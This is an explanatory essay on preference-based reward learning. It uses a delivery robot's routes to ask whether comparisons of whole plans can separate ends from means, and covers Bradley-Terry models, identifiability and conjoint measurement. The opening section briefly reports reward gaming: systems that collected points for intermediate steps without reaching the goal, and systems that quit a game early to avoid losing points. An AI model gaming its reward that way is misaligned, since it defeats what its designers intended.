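# Can comparisons of complete plans separate what people want from how they want it done?

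## What does a choice between two complete plans tell a learner?

Preference-based reward learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a system infers what people want from comparisons. A person looks at two courses of action and says which is better. From many such answers, the system estimates a rule for scoring any course of action, then searches for behaviour that scores well.

The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Classically, an engineer specifies the reward beforehand, but for many tasks nobody knows how to do that well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic. It also lists ways in which plausible rewards have gone wrong. For example, some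 systems collected points for intermediate steps and never reached the goal, and others left a game early to avoid losing points. Comparing is much easier than specifying a reward, because the person only has to recognise the better of two things.

A choice between two complete plans tells a learner which plan the user prefers, but the reason is less clear. Suppose a parcel delivery robot can follow route A, which takes 20 minutes and crosses a pedestrian zone twice, or route B, which takes 26 minutes and never crosses the zone. The user looks at both and picks B. The user evidently accepted six extra minutes for something about B, and the obvious guess is that it avoids the pedestrian zone. But the routes also differ in many other ways, and the learner knows only that the user chose B.

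### States, actions and returns

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, what time it is, and perhaps where the pedestrians are. An action is what the robot does next, such as turning left at a corner. The environment consists of the available states and actions and the rules for what follows from each action. A complete plan, called a trajectory in the technical literature, is the sequence of all states and actions from start to finish. A segment is a stretch of a complete plan, such as the ninety seconds in which the robot crosses the zone.

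A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of a plan, and the return of a plan is the sum of those numbers. Suppose that each minute adds −1 to the return and each crossing adds −4. Route A has a return of −20 − 8 = −28 and route B has a return of −26, which is higher by 2. The numbers −1 and −4 are feature weights, the amounts that one unit of each attribute adds to the return. Much work on robots uses reward functions of this kind, which are weighted sums of measurable features, because they have only a few numbers to learn.

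Many models also discount, which means that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ that of the second, and so on. If γ is 0.99 per minute, a crossing after two minutes costs 3.92 and the same crossing after fifteen minutes costs 3.44. Whether people discount in this way when they compare two plans is an open modelling choice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, left discounting out, and remarked that this amounts to treating the person as indifferent about when things happen within a clip. The delivery example follows them, so each route's return depends only on its total minutes and its total crossings.

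### The Bradley-Terry model

A user who picks route B today may pick route A tomorrow, and the choice is nearly random when the user values the two almost equally. A learner therefore needs a preference model, an assumed rule that links a person's choices to the hidden reward function. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is by far the most common.

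Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a few lines. Give each item a positive strength p, and let the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j be pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for scores that may be negative, so write each strength as e raised to the power of a score. For complete plans the score is the return, and the formula becomes

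P(B over A) = e^G(B) / (e^G(A) + e^G(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(B) − G(A)))

Dividing top and bottom by e^G(B) gives the second form, in which the two returns appear only as a difference. When the difference is zero, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as B's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

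With a minute still costing 1, the model makes these predictions for the delivery robot:

| Cost of one crossing | Return of A | Return of B | Probability that the user picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22 | −26 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −26 | −26 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −28 | −26 | 0.88 |
| 6 | −32 | −26 | 0.998 |

The absolute size of the numbers matters too. If the penalty is 2 per minute and 8 per crossing, the ratio is the same as in the third row, but the gap between the routes doubles to 4 and the probability of B rises from 0.88 to 0.98. In this model, scaling up the rewards makes the chooser more consistent.

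The last row of the table probably overstates how reliably a real person would choose the better option. People misread the screen or press the wrong button, even when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the probability of any choice at 0.95. A deeper doubt is whether people compare sums of rewards at all. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that they instead compare how far each segment falls short of the best available decisions.

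### Fitting a reward function to many choices

Given a preference model, the learner can infer rewards from choices. It starts with a reward function that has adjustable parameters, which may be two feature weights or the millions of weights in a neural network. For each recorded comparison, it computes the returns of both plans and uses them to calculate the probability of the choice the person made. The product of these probabilities over all comparisons is the likelihood, which measures how well the current parameters account for the choices. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) write the likelihood in this form for complete plans. The learner then adjusts the parameters to maximize the likelihood.

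In practice, programmers take the negative logarithm of each probability and minimize the sum, which is called the cross-entropy loss. For the single choice of B, the loss is 4.02 if a crossing costs 1 and 0.13 if a crossing costs 4. The choice therefore counts heavily against a crossing cost of 1 and hardly at all against a cost of 4.

But one choice cannot pin the figure down. The penalty goes on shrinking as the cost of a crossing rises, to 10, to 100 and beyond, because nothing in the data pulls the other way. Suppose the user faces the same pair on ten days, and picks B on eight of them and A on two. The best fit is now the cost at which the model predicts B with probability 0.8. That needs a lead of about 1.39 for B, which puts a crossing at about 3.7. It was the two apparently inconsistent answers that made a finite estimate possible. (The calculation takes the cost of a minute as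 known, which a real learner could not do.)

Real data sets contain many different pairs, and fitting a function to them takes a few extra steps. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the person could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and dropped declined comparisons from the data. They set aside some of the answers to check that the fitted function also predicted choices it had not been fitted to, and they penalised extreme parameter values.

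The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps a probability distribution over the feature weights instead of a single best estimate. Each answer raises the probability of the weights that predicted it and lowers the probability of the rest. The robot then asks about the pair of plans it expects to learn the most from.

### Origins and present use

Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups, led by Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng, with introducing the approach independently in 2011. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) uses swarm robotics to explain the motive. An engineer may know what the swarm should do but be unable to write a reward for the individual robot or demonstrate what it should do. The engineer can still watch two attempts and rank them.

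In their procedure, the robot showed one complete plan at a time and the expert ranked it against the best so far. They described each plan by the share of time it spent in different kinds of situation, and fitted a weight to each kind so that preferred plans scored higher by a margin. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn to act competently on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and scheduling a cancer treatment.

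Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks and to much harder tasks, including Atari games and simulated walking robots. Their raters saw segments of one to two seconds rather than complete plans, and needed three to five seconds for each answer. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on whole plans, for less than ten times the human effort. With about an hour of a person's time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

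The best-known application today is the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the two "plans" are two written answers to the same request. The score applies to the whole answer, usually without discounting. According to Lambert's book, last revised in November 2026, most preference tuning of language models relies on Bradley-Terry models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks that the company engages workers to do through outside platforms.

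Robotics is closer to the delivery example. Merker and colleagues had a robot arm carry a cup of coffee or a kitchen utensil across a cluttered surface. They used choices between two complete movements to infer weights for features such as the distance to a person, the distance to a laptop and how upright the cup stays. For robots that move through crowds, *SPLC* (2026) replaces the human judge with labels that a program generates from fixed criteria, on the grounds that people often struggle to give enough accurate answers. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies two separate problems with two-way choices, describing them as "ambiguous and noisy".

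### What more answers cannot settle

Noise is the easier of the two to deal with, since more answers average it out. Ambiguity can remain however many answers come in. The technical term for its absence is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to recover it, provided the assumed model is right. Consider two reward functions for the delivery robot:

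- −1 per minute, −4 per crossing
- −1 per minute, −4 per crossing, +30 for leaving the depot

Every route begins at the depot, so the 30-point bonus for leaving it is added to both sides of every comparison and cancels. The two functions therefore assign the same probability to every choice, and no number of comparisons between routes can distinguish them.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the learned function is used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in general terms while working out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using various kinds of data. The bonus is harmless for choosing a route, because both functions rank all the routes alike. But suppose the owner also uses the function to decide whether a delivery is worth making, with staying in the depot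 scored at zero. Route B scores −26 under the first function, so the robot stays in the depot, but +4 under the second, so it sets out.

So asking whether comparisons reveal "what the user wants" makes little sense unless we say which quantity we mean. There are at least three candidates for the user who picked B, and an argument that settles one may not settle the others.

The trade-off between two attributes, such as how many extra minutes this user would accept to avoid one crossing, is a ratio of two feature weights. Knowing that ratio would let the robot choose sensibly between routes the user has never seen, as long as minutes and crossings are the attributes that matter.

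*The place of value within a plan.* A reward function might deduct 4 points when the robot enters the pedestrian zone, spread that deduction over the whole crossing, or deduct 4 points per crossing once the parcel arrives. A user could be reacting to any of these moments, and a designer who wants to correct the robot halfway through a delivery has to know which steps are bad.

Two users may pick B for different reasons, and a learner can't tell from the choice alone which reason a user has. One may object to robots driving among pedestrians, whatever the outcome. The other may avoid the zone only because a collision there could damage the parcel. If the robot gets a box that no collision can damage, only the first user still has a reason to wait the extra six minutes.

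## What makes something an end and not a means?

The undamageable box removes one possible bad result and leaves the road unchanged. This kind of comparison can tell ends from means only after we have decided what counts as the result, which different fields define differently.

In the delivery example, an end is a feature of the result, such as when and where the parcel arrives. A means is a feature of how the robot gets there, such as which roads it uses; another word for this is the manner. These definitions go by place in the plan. Everyday talk about ends and means is also about reasons, and the two can come apart:

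| | Wanted for its own sake | Wanted for what it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of the result | The recipient enjoys having the present | The parcel arrives by three, in time for a meeting |
| Feature of the manner | The robot keeps away from pedestrians, even if no harm could follow | The robot keeps away from pedestrians so that nobody knocks the parcel off |

A learner can at least see whether a feature belongs to the result or to the manner, though not why anybody wants it.

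### Final and instrumental value

Philosophers say that something has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the idea with a chain of reasons. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the chain reaches something that is just good, with no further reason to give.

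If only the last item in the chain has value of its own, then a chain that skips some of the middle steps is no worse. So a user who wants the quiet road only for the parcel's sake should be equally happy with any other road that delivers the parcel just as well.

One thing can be valued both as an end and as a means, which makes the two hard to separate. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983) separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. A thing is intrinsically good if it is good because of what it is like in itself, and extrinsically good if it is good because of its relations to other things. One of her examples is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Its owner may treasure it for its own sake, but only because it is a pan and has a role in the kitchen. Similarly, someone might care about a considerate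 route for its own sake, but only on trips that get the parcel delivered.

To test whether something has final value, the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed imagining it in complete isolation and asking whether it would still be good. The frying pan would probably fail this test, and so would a considerate route that leads nowhere, although the people who value them don't treat them as mere tools. It seems better to keep the result the same and vary the route.

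The origin of a preference also does not settle whether it is for an end or a means. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) consider the objection that people value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana only as a means of feeling connected to her. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain how the attitude arose without making it instrumental. Likewise, a user who started to dislike crossings after an accident may now dislike them even where no accident could happen.

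### Outcomes that include the process

Economists usually assume that people choose between outcomes, which leaves open how much an outcome includes. Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes culmination outcomes, which cover only how things end up, from comprehensive outcomes, which also cover the process of choice. His example is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted to sit in it if the host insisted, but would not rush to grab it. The guest ends up in the chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same.

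Sen argues that we can still describe the guest as maximising something, but that some familiar regularities of choice fail. A guest who never takes the best seat will choose a stool over a wooden chair when those are the only options. If the host adds an armchair, the guest will take the wooden chair. Adding the armchair reverses the guest's choice between the other two seats, which should not happen if the guest simply picks the most comfortable seat.

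A complete plan lies between Sen's two kinds of outcome. It includes much more than the arrival, but it leaves out who chose the route and what the alternatives were unless somebody writes these details into the states. A user might accept a crossing that the town council had approved but not one that the delivery company chose by itself. Comparing the two routes on the screen would not reveal this preference.

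Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, turn the general idea into an economic concept, procedural utility, which is the well-being people get from how decisions are made and how others treat them, apart from what they gain or lose as a result. Their leading example is a study of court-ordered arbitration in US federal courts, where the parties to disputes worth up to $800,000 could accept an award or go to trial. Litigants who judged the process fair were much more likely to accept, whatever the award. The size of the award also mattered, but much less. One weakness is that the litigants rated the fairness themselves, and those who liked their award may have thought better of the process.

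A Swiss study comes closer to holding the result fixed. Swiss cantons differ in how far citizens can use referendums and initiatives, and foreign residents live under the resulting policies without a vote. In more than 6,000 interviews, both groups reported more satisfaction with life where these rights were stronger, but the effect was about three times as large for citizens. Frey and colleagues attribute much of the citizens' gain to taking part. Some of it may still come from the policies themselves, since citizens can push for policies that suit them better than they suit foreign residents.

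Experiments can control the outcome more tightly. *Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* compares getting an outcome by acting with getting it by doing nothing, and finds that this difference can reverse people's preferences.

Such findings make it hard to argue that people care only about results. But they apply only loosely to the delivery robot, because procedural utility concerns people who are themselves subject to a procedure. The user picks route B from a screen, and it is pedestrians who have to deal with the robot.

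### Goals and preferences in automated planning

In automated planning, a branch of AI, a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. Often many plans reach the same goal, so users need a way to say which they prefer. Son and Pontelli (2005), in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, describe a three-leg trip with ten ways to travel each leg, which gives 1,000 plans that all end in the same place.

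Son and Pontelli separate goals from preferences. A plan has to achieve the goal, but it can fail to satisfy a preference and still be a solution. Someone who has to be at the airport and prefers a taxi will drive if no taxi is available. A planner that treated the taxi as a requirement would find no plan in that case.

In their formal version, a plan s₀ a₁ s₁ … aₙ sₙ achieves the goal if the goal holds in the last state, sₙ. Preferences can concern any state, any action or the whole sequence, and can use operators such as "always" and "eventually". The language can distinguish "never call a taxi", which is about an action, from "never have a taxi outside the house", which is about states and also excludes plans in which a taxi is there without anyone having called it.

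PDDL, a widely used language for describing planning problems, has offered something similar since version 3.0. Green explains in *PDDL 3.0* that a plan had to meet every goal in earlier versions, but the newer version has soft goals, which a plan may miss for a penalty. In a recent application, *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026), an operator can ask for one update to come before another, and a plan with the updates in the wrong order is still possible but receives a higher penalty.

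How strongly someone wants something is a poor guide to whether it is an end. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) allows both ends and means to be either hard requirements or soft preferences, so a user can insist on how something is done and be flexible about the result. In an example on the reference site planning.wiki, the penalty is 10 points if a lorry does not visit London before Glasgow and 5 if it does not finish at the depot, so the order of the visits matters twice as much as where the lorry finishes.

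These languages do not record the user's reasons either. Son and Pontelli imagine a user who wants to get to school as cheaply as possible and expresses this as a preference for walking. The formula describes an action, but the user cares about the money. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) compares plans partly by their causal links, which record that one action produces something a later action needs. A causal link shows what an action contributes to the plan, but not whether the user would still want the action if it contributed nothing.

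### The redescription objection

The planners' definition puts the goal in the last state, so what counts as a goal depends on which facts a state includes. Suppose the robot's designer adds a fact called "has crossed", which is false at the depot, becomes true at the first crossing and stays true from then on. The rule "never cross the pedestrian zone" still allows the same routes, but what was a condition on the manner is now equivalent to a condition on the last state, "finish with 'has crossed' false".

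The same trick works for every feature of how a plan is carried out. If the last state contains a full record of the steps that led to it, then any ranking of complete plans is also a ranking of last states. The whole history then counts as the outcome, so every means becomes part of an end, and the distinction between means and ends seems to disappear.

Frey and colleagues consider a version of this objection and agree that a fair procedure is an outcome if "outcome" covers everything people value. But they answer that economists in practice use the word for instrumental outcomes, often money, and that the new category is worth having if it helps to explain behaviour. They compare it to transaction costs, which had always been costs but became easier to study once they had a name.

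Frey and colleagues' own evidence shows how hard it is to separate procedures from outcomes. Self-employed people report more job satisfaction than employees, even after adjusting for pay, hours and much else. Frey and colleagues admit that being your own boss could count as either a better procedure or a better outcome, but say they prefer the procedural reading.

Sen's terms give a more useful reply, I think, than an appeal to how economists talk.

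We can treat the comprehensive outcome, which includes how the result came about, as what the user ranks and still distinguish ends from means. To do so, we also keep a narrower description of how things end up. No feature is a means under every possible description, but once someone has chosen a description of the result, it is clear which features lie outside it.

### The fixed-result test

That suggests a test: hold the result fixed, vary the manner, and see whether the preference remains. Write h for a complete plan and r(h) for its result, under a description that the designer has chosen in advance. Take two plans h and h′ that differ in manner but have r(h) = r(h′), and ask the user which is better. If the user prefers one of them, the manner matters to that user, at least given that result. If the user is indifferent within every such pair, the value of a plan depends on its result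 alone:

V(h) = f(r(h)) for some function f.

A reliable preference within a single pair is enough to refute the formula, but indifference within one pair is only weak evidence of indifference in the others.

The original choice between routes A and B does not meet the conditions, because B arrives six minutes later. Perhaps the recipient gets home in 25 minutes, and the user picked B for its arrival time. To rule that out, let the robot wait at the depot for six minutes before it sets off on route A. Both plans now take 26 minutes. With a cost of 1 per minute and 4 per crossing, their returns are −34 and −26, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts B with a probability of 0.9997. If crossings cost nothing, the returns are equal and the probability is 0.5. (The wait is itself a difference in manner, so a careful tester would also check that the user does not mind it.)

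The redescription objection does not refute this test, but it shows how a description of the result can make it uninformative. If r(h) includes the number of crossings, the two plans have different results, as do any plans that differ in crossings. A designer who describes the result that way can no longer use the test to ask whether crossings matter as part of the manner.

A sensible description for the delivery robot would cover what someone could check afterwards without a record of the journey, such as the arrival time and the condition of the parcel. It should also cover lasting effects elsewhere. An injured pedestrian is part of the result, even though the injury happened halfway along the route.

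A preference may also change with the result. Frey and colleagues report that people in lawsuits mind unfair procedures more when they lose. But losing can also have the opposite effect, since someone who loses under a fair procedure has nobody else to blame. Among British workers, being consulted about pay was associated with the same gain in satisfaction at high and low wages. A user who doesn't care about crossings when the parcel arrives on time might care a lot when it arrives late, so the tester would have to repeat the comparison at several arrival times.

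### Three reasons to prefer the safe road

Suppose that a user prefers the safe road, which avoids the pedestrian zone. One user might value safety in itself, another might fear that the robot won't arrive, and a third might follow a rule that robots stay out of pedestrian zones. Here is what each would choose as the tester holds more and more fixed:

| Reason | Both plans show the parcel arriving intact after 26 minutes | Arrival is also equally certain on both roads | The zone is also fenced off and empty |
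|---|---|---|---|
| Fears that the robot won't arrive | Safe road | No preference | No preference |
| Values safety | Safe road | Safe road | No preference |
| Follows the rule | Safe road | Safe road | Safe road |

The first comparison does not separate any of the users. Both plans shown end with a delivery, but the worried user may be thinking of other days when the robot would get stuck in the crowd. The tester therefore has to make the chances of each result equal across the plans, as well as showing the same result, and the user has to believe they are equal. The worried user then has no reason left to prefer the safe road, and a comparison with an empty zone separates the person who values safety from the one who follows the rule.

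"Values safety" could still describe someone who wants nobody to get hurt, which is a concern about results, or someone who objects to exposing people to danger even if nobody gets hurt, which is a concern about the manner. Both prefer the safe road when the zone is busy, and neither minds the zone when it is empty. The tester cannot tell them apart by varying the danger while holding the chance of injury fixed, because the danger is the chance of injury. Asking about past trips on which nobody got hurt might help, but only if users judge those trips by what actually happened.

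The rule-follower's reasons are no clearer. This user may fear a fine, may trust the council to know which places are dangerous, or may think that rules should be followed whatever the consequences. The tester can remove the first reason by promising that there will be no fine, and can then rule out other consequences one at a time. Even if the preference survives, it may still depend on a consequence that nobody has thought of.

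The test also doesn't show how much the rule matters. In the planners' terms, it could be a strong constraint, which the user wouldn't break to save any amount of time, or a soft one with a penalty equal to seven minutes. Users with either kind of constraint give the same answer when both plans take 26 minutes, so the tester has to let the arrival time vary again to tell them apart.

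## When do choices between whole routes reveal what safety is worth in minutes?

Once the tester lets the arrival time vary, a user's choices can show how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid the pedestrian zone. Under the right conditions, a handful of comparisons can be enough to find that number.

A route's adjusted time is its travel time plus w minutes for each crossing, where w is the most extra travel time the user would accept to avoid one crossing. With the feature weights used so far, −1 per minute and −4 per crossing, w is 4. We assume for now that the user always picks the route with the lower adjusted time.

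### A lower and an upper limit

Route A takes 20 minutes and has two crossings, so it costs 20 + 2w. Route B takes 26 minutes and has none. If the user picks B, then

26 ≤ 20 + 2w, so w ≥ 3.

Now offer the user route C, which takes 19 minutes with one crossing, and route D, which takes 24 minutes with none. If the user picks C, then

19 + w ≤ 24, so w ≤ 5.

Avoiding a crossing is therefore worth between 3 and 5 minutes to this user. Both choices are needed to show this, because picking B alone would fit a value of 3 minutes or 300, and a user who doesn't care about crossings at all could also pick C. Someone with an absolute rule against crossings would keep choosing the crossing-free route however long it became, so the learner would never find an upper limit.

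The interval already determines many choices the user has never faced. The robot should accept a crossing that saves 8 minutes and refuse one that saves 2. If a crossing saves 4 minutes, the learner has to ask, and either answer cuts the interval in half. Four such questions shrink it from two minutes to under eight seconds. The routes don't have to differ by fractions of a minute, since a choice between two crossings and seven extra minutes tests whether avoiding one crossing is worth 3.5 minutes.

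Real users will not be that precise. They answer least reliably on the questions that narrow the interval most, because the two routes in those questions are almost equally good. If the true value of safety is 4.2 and the question tests a value of 4, then under the Bradley-Terry model the user has only a 55% chance of answering correctly. A learner that treated the answer as certain would permanently rule out the true value 45% of the time. It is safer to ask several times, or to lower the probability of the values that the answer counts against without ruling them out.

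Even a perfectly consistent user's choice reveals nothing about w when one route is both faster and has fewer crossings. Everyone who dislikes delay and crossings will pick that route, however they weigh one against the other. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to measuring preferences over things with several attributes, call the worse option "dominated" and remove it before asking about trade-offs. To learn w, the tester needs pairs in which the faster route has more crossings.

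### The value of arriving at all

Routes A and B both deliver the parcel. If delivery is worth V minutes to the user, V counts equally for both routes and cancels when they are compared, like the bonus for leaving the depot. Two users with the same w therefore make the same choices between A and B, even if one would barely notice a missing parcel and the other's livelihood depends on it.

This helps in finding w, because the learner can work out how many minutes a crossing counts for without knowing how much the delivery matters. But it also means the learner finds out nothing about the plan's main goal.

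We can learn V only if some of the plans the user compares fail or go somewhere else. Suppose that in one plan the robot meets a blocked road and brings the parcel back after ten minutes, without any crossings. A user who prefers route B to this plan has V ≥ 16, since 26 − V ≤ 10. If the same user would rather have the parcel back after ten minutes than delivered after 70, then V ≤ 60. A plan that leaves the parcel in a locker round the corner could show how much less the user values delivery to the locker than to the door.

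These sums assume that a minute matters equally whether or not the parcel arrives, which is doubtful. During a successful delivery the recipient is waiting, while a failed trip mainly wastes the robot's time. Plans that miss the goal may also be hard to judge. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared their method for learning route preferences with others, including one that showed people paths that did not have to reach the goal. That method did well with simulated users, but human participants rated its pairs of paths a median of 4.5 out of 7 for ease of choosing, compared with 6 for the researchers' method. The pairs also differed in other ways, so the missing goal may not be the only reason.

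### Several prices at once

Suppose a robot's route can pass school gates as well as cross a pedestrian zone. Avoiding one crossing is worth w minutes to the user, and avoiding one gate is worth u minutes. The user prefers a 26-minute route with neither to a 20-minute route with one of each, so w + u ≥ 6. The user then accepts one crossing to save four minutes, so w ≤ 4. Together the two choices imply that u ≥ 2, so the second choice helps set a minimum for u even though neither of its routes passed a school.

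Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, use this method with dozens of weights, all in units of time. Write t(P) for the travel time of path P and φ(P) for the list of how often it does each of the things the user may dislike. If the user prefers P to Q, then

(φ(P) − φ(Q)) · w ≤ t(Q) − t(P),

where w is now a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results. Each such inequality leaves a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The weights that agree with all the user's choices lie in the overlap of the half-spaces, and this region shrinks as answers come in. It can stay wide in some directions. If every route past a school also crossed a pedestrian zone, for example, the choices could reveal only what the two cost together.

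The learner doesn't have to shrink the region to a single point. Suppose only three routes connect the depot to a customer:

| Route | Minutes | Crossings | Cheapest if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | below 2 |
| M | 22 | 1 | between 2 and 4 |
| B | 26 | 0 | above 4 |

The robot takes route M whether w is 2.5 or 3.5. Wilde and colleagues call a set of weights with the same best path an equivalence region. A learner that has already narrowed w to between 3 and 5 needs only one more answer, a choice between M and B. After that, a more precise value of w would not change the route for this delivery.

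It could make a difference for another customer, whose routes will have boundaries at other values of w, so each new pair of start and goal can narrow the estimate of the user's w further. If the city offers trade-offs of every size and the user has one fixed w, unlimited choices recover it. With only A, M and B to compare, consistent answers can show only where w lies relative to the boundaries at 2, 3 and 4. Inconsistent answers can help, as in the first section, because the learner can compare how often the user wavers on each pair, but only if the learner has the right model of the user's inconsistency.

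### Do time and safety have separate scales?

So far, every minute has counted equally against a route, and a route's total penalty has been a sum. Additive conjoint measurement is a theory about when choices between wholes justify adding up separate values for their parts.

Physicists can measure length by laying rods end to end and counting them. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Norman Campbell argued that all basic measurement depends on an operation like this, and that psychology has none. Nobody can lay two feelings of danger end to end, for example. But in 1964 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that comparisons can replace this operation, provided each thing people compare combines two attributes. The economist Gérard Debreu had reached a similar result with different mathematics a few years earlier. Luce and Suppes (2002),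 in *Representational Measurement Theory*, write that this work did perhaps more than any other to persuade psychologists that they could measure things without Campbell's operation.

A fixed step on one attribute can be used to measure steps on another. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a consultant who is choosing an office and cares about the commute and the share of clients nearby. The consultant would accept five more minutes of commuting if that share rose from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, the same five minutes would require a rise to 88%. The steps from 70 to 78 and from 78 to 88 are therefore equally valuable to the consultant, although one is 8 points and the other is 10. By asking more questions of this kind, we can build a scale for clients in equal steps of value, without assuming that every percentage point counts the same.

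For the delivery robot, the result would be a scale T for time and a scale S for crossings such that the user always prefers the route with the lower T + S. Either scale can be curved. Such scales exist only if the user's choices meet several conditions, two of which are easy to check on a small table.

One requirement is independence. If the user prefers 20 minutes to 25 when there are no crossings, they must also prefer 20 when there are two crossings. Likewise, their preference between numbers of crossings must not depend on the travel time. Independence is why the shared destination did not affect the comparison. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that it is easy to find cases where independence fails, such as a diner who prefers red wine with beef but white wine with fish.

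Independence alone is not enough. Luce and Suppes explain why with a graph that has one curve for each level of an attribute. Independence means the curves don't cross, but some sets of non-crossing curves still can't be turned into parallel lines by stretching the axes.

The additional condition is called double cancellation. Consider a user for whom each crossing costs 6 minutes. The table gives the total cost of nine plans:

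| Travel time | No crossings | One crossing | Two crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| 25 minutes | 25 | 31 | 37 |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 36 | 42 |

The learner cannot see these numbers, only the choices that follow from them. The user prefers 25 minutes with no crossings to 20 minutes with one, and 30 minutes with one crossing to 25 minutes with two. If T and S exist, these choices mean that

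T(25) + S(0) < T(20) + S(1)

T(30) + S(1) < T(25) + S(2)

Add the two inequalities. T(25) and S(1) appear on both sides, so they cancel, leaving

T(30) + S(0) < T(20) + S(2).

The user must therefore prefer 30 minutes with no crossings to 20 minutes with two, as they do in the table (30 against 32). Double cancellation requires the same inference to hold for any three levels of time and any three of safety. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) applies the condition beyond objects and routes, to a person whose preferences depend on their own interests and those of one other person.

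Proving that the scales exist also requires technical assumptions, such as enough intermediate levels to find exact matches. When three or more attributes matter, a stronger form of independence makes double cancellation unnecessary.

The scales have a common unit, but the zero point of each is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every value of S and subtracting 100 from every value of T changes none of the user's choices. So the choices can show that two crossings matter as much as twelve minutes, but there is no fact about what share of a route's total score comes from safety. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to ask whether safety is "more important" than time, because the answer depends on how many crossings the user is weighing against how many minutes.

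### What a deadline does to the price

Suppose the parcel is a hot lunch due in 27 minutes, and being late bothers the user as much as 3 extra minutes of travel. A crossing still counts as 6 minutes. The user prefers 25 minutes with no crossings to 20 minutes with one, which implies that w is at least 5. But the user also prefers 24 minutes with one crossing, which counts as 30, to 28 minutes with none, which counts as 31. That implies that w is at most 4.

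No single w fits both choices, so a learner that looked for one would find an empty interval. Separate scales T and S still exist, with T jumping by 3 at the deadline and S unchanged. The user cares about crossings as much as before, but the four minutes between 24 and 28 matter more than usual because they include the deadline.

A deadline can also change how much crossings matter. Perhaps the user minds them because someone in the crowd might knock the lunch over, and minds that less once the lunch is late and cold. Suppose each crossing now adds 6 to a route's total if the lunch is on time and 3 if it is late. The last row of the table becomes 33, 36 and 39. The user still prefers 25 minutes with no crossings to 20 minutes with one (25 against 26), and 30 minutes with one crossing to 25 minutes with two (36 against 37). But the user now prefers 20 minutes with two crossings to 30 minutes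 with none (32 against 33).

These choices violate double cancellation, so no pair of scales, linear or curved, can reproduce them. Independence still holds, because the user always prefers fewer crossings and an earlier lunch, so a test of independence alone would miss the problem. Bouyssou and Pirlot use an almost identical ranking, with letters in place of minutes and crossings, to show that independence does not guarantee that such scales exist.

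According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many authors blame failures of independence on badly chosen attributes, and choosing better ones works here. If the designer counts crossings on late deliveries separately from those on punctual ones and adds a penalty for lateness, a weighted sum can again rank the plans. But each new attribute adds a weight to learn. With a separate attribute for every possible plan, a weighted sum could fit any ranking but would predict nothing about new plans.

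A user may accept more extra minutes for safety in some cases than in others, and the difference can also hint at the user's reasons. Someone who objects to robots driving among pedestrians has no obvious reason to object less when the lunch is cold, whereas someone who worries about the lunch does. This is only a hint, because even someone who cares about the manner of delivery for its own sake may care more or less depending on the result.

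In practice, nobody has enough answers to check these conditions for every combination of levels. For finite data, Bouyssou and Pirlot recommend a more direct method, which is to turn each choice into an inequality and have a computer check whether any values of T and S satisfy them all. If any do, there are usually many, and the analyst can ask further questions to choose among them. If none do, the analyst can look for values that violate as few answers as possible, or ask the person to reconsider some answers. Building a scale step by step, as in the example of the consultant, seems to be rare in applied work. It requires people to say when two options, often imaginary, are exactly equal, and an error in an early step affects all the later ones.

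### People pricing their own traffic rules

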